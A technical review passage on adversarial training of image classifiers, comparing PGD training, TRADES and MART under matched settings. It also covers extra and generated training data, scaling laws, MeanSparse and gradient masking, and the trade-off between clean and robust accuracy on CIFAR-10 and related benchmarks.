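Pang and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 training settings of 21 published methods. The methods trained for 30 to 300 passes through the data, with batch sizes from 32 to 256. Weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. Mądry and colleagues used 0.0002, as did the TRADES paper, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005.

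Pang and colleagues then varied only the weight decay on a WRN-34-10. PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps, here run from five starting points.

| Training | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| PGD training | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| PGD training | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50% | 54.60% | 50.94% |
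| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04% | 57.41% | 53.83% |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points for PGD training and 2.9 points for TRADES. With equal weight decay, TRADES led by 2.2 points at the lower value and 1.6 at the higher. But TRADES would have led by 5.1 points if it alone had used the higher value, and PGD training would have led by 1.3 if it alone had. Clean accuracy hardly changed, which may be why so few people had paid attention to the setting.

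The same increase in weight decay raised TRADES from 51.85% to 54.64% when the perturbation limit, ε = 0.031, and another setting described below were taken from the TRADES code. Five repeated runs at the higher weight decay averaged 54.28%, compared with 53.08% for the released network. This put TRADES, a method from early 2019, back at the top of the AutoAttack list for networks trained without extra data. Pang and colleagues describe the gain as about four points, but only their wider network gained that much. The WRN-34-10 gained between 2.0 and 2.9 points.

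They considered whether weight decay helps only by delaying overfitting, since networks with less of it learn faster and overfit sooner. When they cut the learning rate earlier, before the networks with low weight decay had started to overfit, higher weight decay still gave better robustness. In plots of the area around test images, the images lie further from the decision boundary when weight decay is higher, which suggests another reason it helps.

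The other setting concerns batch normalisation, which rescales each channel in the network by its mean and variance. In train mode the network computes these from the current batch of images, and in eval mode it uses averages stored from earlier batches. Either mode can be used when generating the adversarial images for training. The TRADES code uses eval mode, while Mądry and colleagues and Rice and colleagues used train mode. Across six architectures with PGD training, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.3 and +0.2 points. A method that uses eval mode can therefore appear to lose less clean accuracy because of this setting rather than its loss function.

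Pang and colleagues prefer eval mode because the attack runs the network once per step, and in train mode each run on half-finished adversarial images changes the stored averages that the network later uses on test images.

Batch size, optimiser and weight averaging also matter. On WRN-34-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%, though raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the loss. Switching from the usual optimiser, gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging the weights over the course of training added 1.4 points to PGD training, slightly more than switching to TRADES did.

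Pang and colleagues also tested weakening the training attack by stopping it early on each image. On a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.52%. It lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points under PGD-10, but by 1.9 points under AutoAttack.

### The three losses in matched runs

A fair comparison needs the same network, the same training settings and a strong attack. Four studies nearly meet these conditions for CIFAR-10, and three of them include MART.

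Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to see which choices matter. To compare losses, they trained a WRN-28-10 with 200 passes through the data, a weight decay of 0.0005 and early stopping. They ran plain PGD training ten times. For each of the other losses, they trained two networks and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on validation images. They also repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra images labelled by a separate network. Their test combines parts of AutoAttack with another attack that targets each wrong class in turn. On two released networks, its results were within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's.

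Pang and colleagues' runs cover PGD training and TRADES. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 with PGD training, TRADES and MART for 100 passes each. They kept the weights that did best under PGD-20 on a tenth of the training images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (June 2026) also trained with all three losses for 100 passes, on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, as baselines for a module that rescales a network's activations.

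Each cell in the table gives per cent accuracy on clean data, under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack, in that order. Pang and colleagues used PGD-10 instead of PGD-20, and their rows use eval mode and a weight decay of 0.0005. The last figure in Gowal and colleagues' rows comes from their own combined test.

| Study | Network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 84.85 / – / 50.80 | 82.74 / – / 51.91 | 80.51 / – / 51.93 |
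| Gowal and colleagues, extra images | WRN-28-10 | 90.93 / – / 58.41 | 88.36 / – / 59.45 | 90.45 / – / 58.25 |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 83.48 / 53.64 / 48.75 | 81.45 / 53.51 / 49.06 | – |
| Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.38 / 56.04 / 51.93 | 85.48 / 57.45 / 53.80 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 81.98 / 51.69 / 48.19 | 81.83 / 53.41 / 49.84 | 81.01 / 54.58 / 48.10 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 85.04 / 49.12 / 44.28 | 84.02 / 51.59 / 46.98 | 81.92 / 52.12 / 45.88 |
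| Gonçalves and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.57 / 51.58 / 48.18 | 86.39 / 52.69 / 49.33 | 86.79 / 53.05 / 48.51 |

The table omits a WRN-34-10 comparison by Huang and colleagues because its networks don't seem to have been trained under the same settings. In that comparison, the clean and AutoAttack figures for TRADES are those of the released network, and three of the MART figures are identical to those in the MART paper.

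Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row. Huang et al. and Gonçalves et al. describe nearly the same settings for ResNet-18, yet their PGD-trained networks differ by 3.9 points under AutoAttack. The network from Gonçalves et al. does better on clean images and worse under attack. They may have tested it at the end of training, after robust overfitting had set in, which would produce this pattern, but this is a guess.

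### Which differences exceed the noise

Runs with identical settings but different random starting weights give slightly different results. Gowal and colleagues' ten PGD-trained networks had a robust accuracy of 50.80% ± 0.23, or 58.41% ± 0.25 with extra images. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES five times at each of two nearly equal limits and found standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.24 points.

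If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.25, or about 0.35. A difference of less than twice that, about 0.7 points, could easily be chance. This is only a rough guide, because the measured spreads come from large networks and the table also includes small ones.

By that standard, TRADES beats PGD training under AutoAttack in six of the seven rows, by 1.0 to 2.7 points. Its 0.3-point lead in the remaining row, Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, is within the noise. Because TRADES is ahead in every row, its advantage is very unlikely to be due to one group's code.

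TRADES also has lower clean accuracy in every row, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Single comparisons of clean accuracy are less reliable, since it varied by ±1.20 points across Gowal and colleagues' ten runs without extra images. Early stopping may contribute to this variation, because it can pick quite different points in training from one run to the next.

TRADES may lead partly because it was set to favour robustness more. Gowal and colleagues tested this by training plain PGD networks with a larger limit, ε = 9.6/255, and attacking them at the usual 8/255. Without extra images, these networks scored 83.60% on clean images and 51.81% under attack, compared with 82.74% and 51.91% for TRADES. The difference in robustness is well within the noise, so a small increase in ε improved robustness about as much as the TRADES loss did. With extra images, PGD training at the larger limit reached 58.77% under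 attack, 0.7 points behind TRADES. Gowal and colleagues say that TRADES didn't gain in the same way from a larger limit.

They also changed the attack used in TRADES training. The original attack raises the KL divergence, which can produce harmless changes. Replacing it with an attack that raises the cross-entropy increased robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76% without extra images, but lowered it from 59.45% to 58.98% with them. Only the increase is larger than the noise threshold. Using the KL attack in plain PGD training lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 48.53% and raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points.

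MART's results are less consistent. It beats PGD training by more than the noise in two of five rows (by 1.1 and 1.6 points) and is level with it in the other three. It trails TRADES by 0.8 to 1.7 points in four rows. In the fifth, Gowal and colleagues' runs without extra images, MART matches TRADES under attack but is 2.2 points worse on clean images.

### MART's gap between PGD and AutoAttack

Under PGD-20 alone, MART would have won every comparison in the table that reports it. In Huang and colleagues' runs it leads TRADES by 1.2 points under PGD-20 and trails by 1.7 under AutoAttack. Going from PGD-20 to AutoAttack costs the three methods different amounts:

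| Study and network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

PGD-20 overestimates the robustness of PGD training and TRADES by almost the same amount, so it still ranks those two correctly here. It overestimates MART's robustness by 1.1 to 3.0 points more than theirs. Gowal and colleagues found the same problem and attribute it to moderate gradient masking, which makes weak attacks such as PGD-20 less effective. In their most extreme case, a very large MART network trained with extra images had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 and 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

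This is far milder than what happened to k-winners-take-all. MART's robustness is mostly real, and the masking only makes its gain look larger than it is. But masking can also affect training. Early stopping usually relies on PGD to choose the best weights, so for MART it may favour weights that mask gradients more. Gowal and colleagues therefore advise using strong attacks on the validation images too.

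It is not settled why MART's loss would mask gradients. Two plausible explanations start from its boosted cross-entropy, which rewards probability on the correct class and penalises probability on the most likely wrong class.

One possibility is that MART's logits are so large that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero, which stalls PGD. Croce and Hein found another defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing its logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. MART might encourage large logits because its loss rewards a wide gap between the right class and its closest rival more strongly than ordinary cross-entropy does. With only two classes, it pushes the logits apart twice as hard, against the same weight decay. However, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the logits would have to be very large before it failed for this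 reason.

The other possibility is that MART changes the direction of the gradient. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, MART's boosted version rewards a network for spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes. An attack on the cross-entropy pushes up the logits of the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. If two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, it pushes five times as hard towards the first as towards the second, but if they have 0.3 each, it pushes equally towards both. If the changes that favour one class work against the other, the attack may then make little progress towards either, a problem that a targeted attack avoids by aiming at a single class.

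The evidence fits both explanations. Huang and colleagues also ran the CW attack, which raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one. It lowered accuracy below the PGD-20 result by 4.6 points for MART, 2.5 for TRADES and 1.3 for PGD training. The drops for Gonçalves and colleagues' ResNet-18s rank the same way, at 3.9, 2.7 and 0.9 points. Much of MART's extra drop therefore appears as soon as the attack stops using cross-entropy. Running PGD-20 on a MART network with its logits divided by a constant would help separate the two explanations. If the scale of the logits is the cause, the attack should become much stronger.

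Gowal and colleagues showed that training on the gap between logits can cause masking. In plain PGD training, they replaced the training attack's cross-entropy loss with the margin, which is the gap that the CW attack raises. The resulting network scored 54.72% under a 40-step margin attack but 48.79% under their strongest tests, a fall of 5.9 points. The fall was 3.1 points when the training attack used cross-entropy. MART's training attack also uses cross-entropy, and the closest wrong class enters only through the loss that updates the weights, so this result is at most suggestive about MART.

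In recent work, PGD-20 still makes gains look larger than they are. An activation module by Gonçalves and colleagues raised the accuracy of their PGD-trained ResNet-18 by 9.5 points under PGD-20 but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

Most matched comparisons use CIFAR-10, but the methods don't rank in the same order on every dataset. Gonçalves and colleagues also trained models with the three losses on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

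| Dataset | Network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 21.26% | 23.05% | 22.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 23.70% | 25.51% | 23.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 16.42% | 14.80% | 16.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-34-10 | 18.79% | 18.20% | 19.31% |

On CIFAR-100, TRADES leads PGD training by 1.8 points on both networks, much as it does on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, TRADES comes last on both networks and MART comes first. MART leads PGD training there by only 0.5 points, which would be within the noise on CIFAR-10, but TRADES trails PGD training by 1.6 points on the ResNet-18.

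PGD-20 would not have revealed this either. Under that attack, the same TRADES network scored 20.74%, slightly ahead of PGD training at 20.34%. One possible cause is the false robustness that Li and colleagues found in some TRADES runs, which is more likely with many classes. The weight β could also be responsible, since researchers chose its usual value of 6 on CIFAR-10 and a different value may suit 200 classes better.

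## 2019 to 2026: extra data, larger networks and the best robust accuracy

Under matched settings, switching from PGD training to TRADES changes CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by one or two percentage points. The best accuracy rose by much more, from 53.08% for the original TRADES network to 73.71% for the leading network by 2024. Both networks used the TRADES loss, as did the intervening leaders described below. Most of the gain came from more and better training images and larger networks.

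### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple two-class problem. Each input is a list of d numbers made of a fixed pattern plus heavy random noise, and the second class has the same pattern with every sign reversed. A linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights can be right about 99% of the time. The weights are mostly noise, but on a new input the noise largely cancels while the pattern adds up.

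The cancellation doesn't protect the classifier from an attacker, who shifts every value according to the sign of its weight. Each noisy weight then helps the attack, and only averaging over many training examples removes the noise. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a fixed ε, the number of examples any learning method needs to be robust grows roughly as √d, while one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.

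Real networks show a similar gap. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) ran the APGD-CE attack on a WRN-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and millions of generated images. Without the attack, the network correctly classified 99.37% of training images and 93.26% of test images, a difference of about 6 points. Under attack, the figures were 94.69% and 73.45%, a difference of about 21 points.

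### Photographs without human labels

In the same two-class problem, one labelled example is enough to label further examples with few mistakes, so the extra data for robustness don't need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* and applied the idea to CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled images.
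2. Choose 500,000 similar images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and label them with that network. These are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a WRN-28-10 on both sets with the TRADES loss.

The result scored 59.53% under AutoAttack, 6.5 points above the original TRADES network, which was larger.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a variant of this loss. For an unlabelled image, it compares the new network's output under attack with the ordinary network's output on the clean image. The ordinary network's output is fixed, so training can't lower the stability term by making the new network's clean output less confident. This can happen in TRADES because it compares two outputs of the network being trained.

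The MART paper also reports results for a network trained with MART on the 500,000 images. This network reached 65.04% accuracy under PGD-20, against 63.10% for Carmon and colleagues' network, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 86.30% against 89.70%. The comparison of released networks showed that its lead under PGD-20 disappeared under AutoAttack.

### Generated images

When suitable photographs are not available, generated images can replace them. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used images from generative models, which learn to produce images resembling their training data. The models were trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, and an ordinary classifier labelled the generated images.

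A variant of ResNet-18 trained with the TRADES loss and 100 million generated images reached 58.50% robust accuracy. The ResNet-18s in the matched comparisons, which used TRADES without extra images, scored 47% to 50%. A WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million images reached 66.1%.

The generated images plausibly help because they fill in the space around the original 50,000 photographs, even though the generator was trained only on those photographs. A network that rarely trains on the same image twice can't memorise its training set, and memorisation is a large part of robust overfitting. The RobustBench leaderboard doesn't mark networks trained this way as using extra data.

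Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) then used a newer diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, their WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy with 50 million generated images, half as many as before. Better images probably explain much of the 4.6-point gain, but some training settings also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

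### How accuracy grows with compute

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of network size, number of images and image quality together. They kept Wang, Pang and colleagues' recipe, including the TRADES loss with β = 5, and trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images.

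They measured image quality with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. They made seven kinds of image, with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65, by varying the generator and its number of steps.

They then fitted formulas for the loss on attacked test images. One of them has the form

L = A/Nʳ + B/Dˢ + E

Here N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. A higher FID changes B and E, so poor images can limit the result no matter how many there are. The formula also predicted the losses for two kinds of image that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

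The fits show how to divide a compute budget between network size and number of images. With good images, the best values of both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so with 100 times the compute, each should be about ten times larger. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for the number of images. With 100 times the compute, the network should then be 29 times larger but the number of images only 3.5 times larger, because more poor images add little.

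By this standard, Wang, Pang and colleagues' network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It scored 71.59%, 0.9 points higher than the larger network. Another of their networks, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7%.

With more compute, they trained a WRN-94-16 on 500 million samples, of which 300 million were unique generated images. This network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

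Scaling further looks unpromising. The fitted curve for robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used. That would occupy 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time for about 3,000 years.

This forecast extends the curve far beyond the data. Three ways of fitting the results gave similar answers, but all assume that the present trend continues, and all rely on one family of networks and one training method. The forecast is best read as a limit on that combination, and a more efficient method might not be subject to it.

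### Images that people also get wrong

The 90% ceiling could come from a flaw in the formula or from the test itself. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong.

The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on these images, 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If people classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the fitted ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

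Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. Some had no recognisable object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had turned the image into a convincing picture of another class.

These results suggest that about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images do not keep their true class when an attacker targets a very robust network within the usual limit of 8/255. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the human estimate 96.46%.

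The study is small, and the raters knew the purpose of the experiment. The images were also unusually hard, since the network misclassifies about 630 test images even without an attack. The exact ceiling is therefore uncertain, but 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark if some attacked images no longer show their labelled class.

### The decoupled KL loss

Most of the progress came from data and scale, but Cui and colleagues worked on the TRADES loss itself. In 2023 they introduced the decoupled Kullback-Leibler (KL) loss, which starts from a proof that, for training, the KL divergence is equivalent to the sum of two simpler losses. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, by Cui, Zhu and colleagues, later developed the decoupled loss further.

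Let p and p′ be the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. Let dⱼₖ be the gap between the logits of classes j and k on the clean image, and d′ⱼₖ the same gap on the attacked one. KL(p‖p′) then has the same gradient as

½ Σ pⱼpₖ(dⱼₖ − d′ⱼₖ)² − Σ pⱼ log p′ⱼ

where the first sum runs over each pair of classes once. The first part is a weighted squared error. Its gradient acts only on the clean logits, with the weights pⱼpₖ and the attacked gaps held constant. The second part is cross-entropy with the clean output as the target, and its gradient acts only on the attacked logits.

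Image A from the MART section belonged to class 1 and had a clean output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and an attacked output of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). For this image, the cross-entropy part pushes the attacked logit of class 1 up at a rate of 0.30, which helps, but the squared error pushes the clean logit of class 1 down at a rate of 0.25. With β = 6, that downward push is 1.47, while the clean term in TRADES pushes the same logit up by only 0.30. TRADES therefore makes the two outputs agree partly by lowering the network's confidence in a correct answer.

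Cui and colleagues made two changes:

- **The squared error also acts on the attacked logits.** In the example, with both parts weighted equally, the upward push on the attacked logit of class 1 grows from 0.30 to 0.55. More of the correction now falls on the attacked output.
- **The weights come from the average output for the image's class.** In the original form they come from the single image. If the network misclassifies that image, its own output gives too much weight to the wrong class, and an average over the class is steadier.

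The improved loss brought only a small measured gain, so the analysis is more useful for understanding TRADES than for making it more robust. On a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images, the new loss reached about 67.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 67.3% for Wang, Pang and colleagues' network with TRADES, and the difference could easily be chance.

### MeanSparse: a change after training

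Amini and colleagues improved trained networks without changing their weights. Their method, MeanSparse, adds a small operation before each activation function. For each channel, it needs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values over the training set. It then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ τσ, and a otherwise

Here a is the incoming value and τ sets the width of the blocked range. If μ = 1, σ = 2 and τ = 0.25, all values from 0.5 to 1.5 become 1, while 1.6 stays 1.6. If the values follow a bell curve, this setting blocks about 20% of them.

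The reasoning is that values near the mean are common, so small differences between them carry little information about the class. An attacker can still use these differences, because many small changes add up. Blocking these differences should therefore weaken the attack more than it lowers the classifier's accuracy.

On one large CIFAR-10 network, raising τ from 0 to 0.25 increased accuracy under APGD-CE from 73.87% to 74.74% and barely changed clean accuracy. At τ = 0.5, accuracy under attack fell to 72.37% and clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower than at τ = 0. MeanSparse depends on prior adversarial training. A ResNet-18 without that training had almost no accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255, even with MeanSparse added.

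Amini and colleagues applied it to leading networks for four threat models. The CIFAR-10 network in the first row is Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16. Swin-L, in the last row, relies on attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other.

| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean, before / after | AutoAttack, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% / 93.63% | 73.71% / 75.28% |
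| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 95.54% / 95.49% | 84.97% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.22% / 75.17% | 42.67% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.92% / 78.86% | 59.56% / 62.12% |

These were the highest AutoAttack figures on RobustBench when the paper appeared. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ result still led in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* compared 98 networks from the leaderboard, the newest of which dated from 2024.

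### Does MeanSparse mask gradients?

Like k-winners-take-all, MeanSparse discards some of a layer's values and makes the output jump, but the jumps are much smaller. A value at the edge of the blocked range jumps by τσ, which is a quarter of a standard deviation at τ = 0.25. In k-WTA with γ = 0.1, a value that drops out falls by about 1.28 standard deviations, and another value takes its place. Each value in MeanSparse also has its own fixed threshold, so a change in one corner of the image can't switch off a value elsewhere in the same layer.

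The order of training also matters, because k-WTA undermined adversarial training, whereas MeanSparse is added after the network has learned from attacks with usable gradients.

It does mask gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. Inside the blocked range the output is constant, so the gradient is zero. They therefore ran two further tests on a PGD-trained ResNet-18, using τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.35:

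| Attack | Without MeanSparse | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.59% | 84.32% | 83.51% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% | 55.50% |
| Adaptive PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.56% | 55.26% |
| Square Attack | 57.37% | 60.30% | 61.52% |

The adaptive attack penalises changes to values inside the blocked range, so it favours changes that get through. It lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points more than ordinary PGD. MeanSparse also raised accuracy under Square Attack, which suggests the benefit isn't only masking.

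Both tests could be stronger. The adaptive attack still receives a zero gradient from every blocked value. Square Attack was much weaker than PGD here even without MeanSparse, so it provides little evidence about the images that are hardest to defend.

BPDA would test MeanSparse more directly. MeanSparse leaves most values unchanged and shifts the rest only slightly, so an attacker could ignore it in the backward pass and use the original network's gradient. Amini and colleagues list ten sets of follow-up experiments, none of which includes this attack. MeanSparse adds just 1.57 points on the record CIFAR-10 network, and a modestly stronger attack could remove that gain. The network's 73.71% without MeanSparse is therefore the safer figure for what adversarial training has achieved.

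*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) also modifies adversarially trained networks and faces the same problem. It replaces the final layer, which multiplies features by weights, with one that measures the features' distance from a typical example of each class. These examples depend partly on the original layer's predictions, so they can change abruptly. Wang warns that ordinary gradient attacks would give a false sense of security, and adds attacks on substitutes, including the network with its original final layer. Attacks of this kind would also be suitable for testing MeanSparse.

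### A claim without adversarial training

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reported higher robust accuracy than any of these, without using adversarial examples in training. Its network replaces ordinary units with oscillators. Each oscillator is a short list of numbers, which can be pictured as a turning arrow of length 1. Neighbouring oscillators influence one another's direction over several steps, which should keep a small disturbance from spreading. The network first learns without labels, by predicting one altered view of an image from another, and then trains on labelled images in the ordinary way.

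Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over several trained networks, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.81%. Without the first stage of training, robust accuracy was 64.98%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained with the first stage scored 0.17%.

These figures are not comparable with MeanSparse's 75.28%. The oscillators start in random positions, so the same image can give different outputs. Habibi and colleagues therefore used the randomised version of AutoAttack, which averages gradients over 20 random starts per step. It runs two versions of APGD and leaves out FAB-T and Square Attack.

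Habibi and colleagues' own tests show that 76.63% is too high. When they transferred adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 to the oscillator network, its accuracy fell to 70.59%. This black-box attack lowered accuracy more than the white-box attacks did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further.

The 16.2-point drop is also unusually large. Similar transfer attacks had lowered the accuracy of the MART network and of Mądry and colleagues' network by less than 1.5 points each.

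Other checks were more reassuring. Square Attack did less damage than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%, and PGD grew stronger with more steps, lowering accuracy from 79.80% after ten steps to 76.10% after 100. But k-WTA also passed several checks before a direct attack broke it.

The result is also fragile. The best network used oscillators with two numbers each. Using four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-number oscillators are too tightly coupled for an attacker to steer individually, but they have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust. No one has yet attacked the network through its oscillator dynamics, so 70.59% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and even that is below the best adversarially trained networks.

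### How much came from the loss

The steps from the original TRADES network to the current record look like this:

| Network | Extra training images | Loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | None | TRADES | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | TRADES | 59.53% |
| Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | TRADES | 66.1% |
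| Wang, Pang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | TRADES | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | TRADES | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | No further training | – | 75.28% |

Robust accuracy rose by 20.6 points in the first five rows, while the loss stayed the same apart from small changes to β. Accuracy rose by 29.7 points from Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%, with PGD training, to Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%. The change of loss explains only a small part of that rise, since TRADES beat PGD training by about 1 to 3 points in matched runs.

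Dividing the rest between data and network size is harder, because a larger network benefits more from extra data. The 2021 results give a rough idea. With generated images, a small network scored about 9 points higher than the TRADES runs without them, and the much larger WRN-70-16 scored another 7.6 points higher with the same number of images. About 4 of those 7.6 points may only make up the difference between a ResNet-18 and the WRN-34-10 that TRADES started with, since Pang and colleagues measured a gap of 4.7 points between the two networks and Gonçalves and colleagues measured 2.4.

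On that basis, the number of images accounts for about 9 of the 20.6 points and the larger network for about 4. The newer generator and its training recipe added 4.6, and the last 3 came from increasing data and network size together. These estimates combine runs from different groups and include changes such as higher weight decay and weight averaging, which each added a point or more. The estimates could easily be off by a few points, but not by enough to make the loss function the main cause.

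None of the groups in the table trained a PGD network at the largest scale for comparison, so we can't tell from the record networks whether TRADES is necessary. Plain PGD training with the same images, network and compute might come within a point or so of their robust accuracy.

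## The cost in clean accuracy, and whether it can be avoided

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network by 7.9 points. Researchers have attributed this drop to the classification task itself, too little data, or a poorly chosen loss function. If the task is the cause, no training method can avoid the drop, but better methods could remove it if the cause is either of the other two.

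### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the trade-off is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time.
- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

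Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore relies mostly on the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. Their average then centres on −0.03y instead of 0.03y, and a classifier that relies on it is right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

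Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification task and proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on it has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. On this task, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

To see why, take an input with the label +1 and x₁ = +1. The attack makes its weak features look like those of the other class, so it can't be distinguished from a clean input with the label −1 whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier has to answer +1 to resist the attack and −1 to be accurate on clean inputs. Clean inputs with a wrong x₁ make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% clean error can follow x₁ on at most a fifth of them. It therefore follows x₁ on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs where x₁ is right. Those make up 95% of the data, so its accuracy under attack is at most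 19%.

More data can't help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. But the bound assumes that the attacker can reverse the weak features and that the reliable feature is sometimes wrong.

People seem to be a counterexample to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since they classify photographs accurately and small changes don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. They found some support for this in linear classifiers trained on MNIST, where the ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them.

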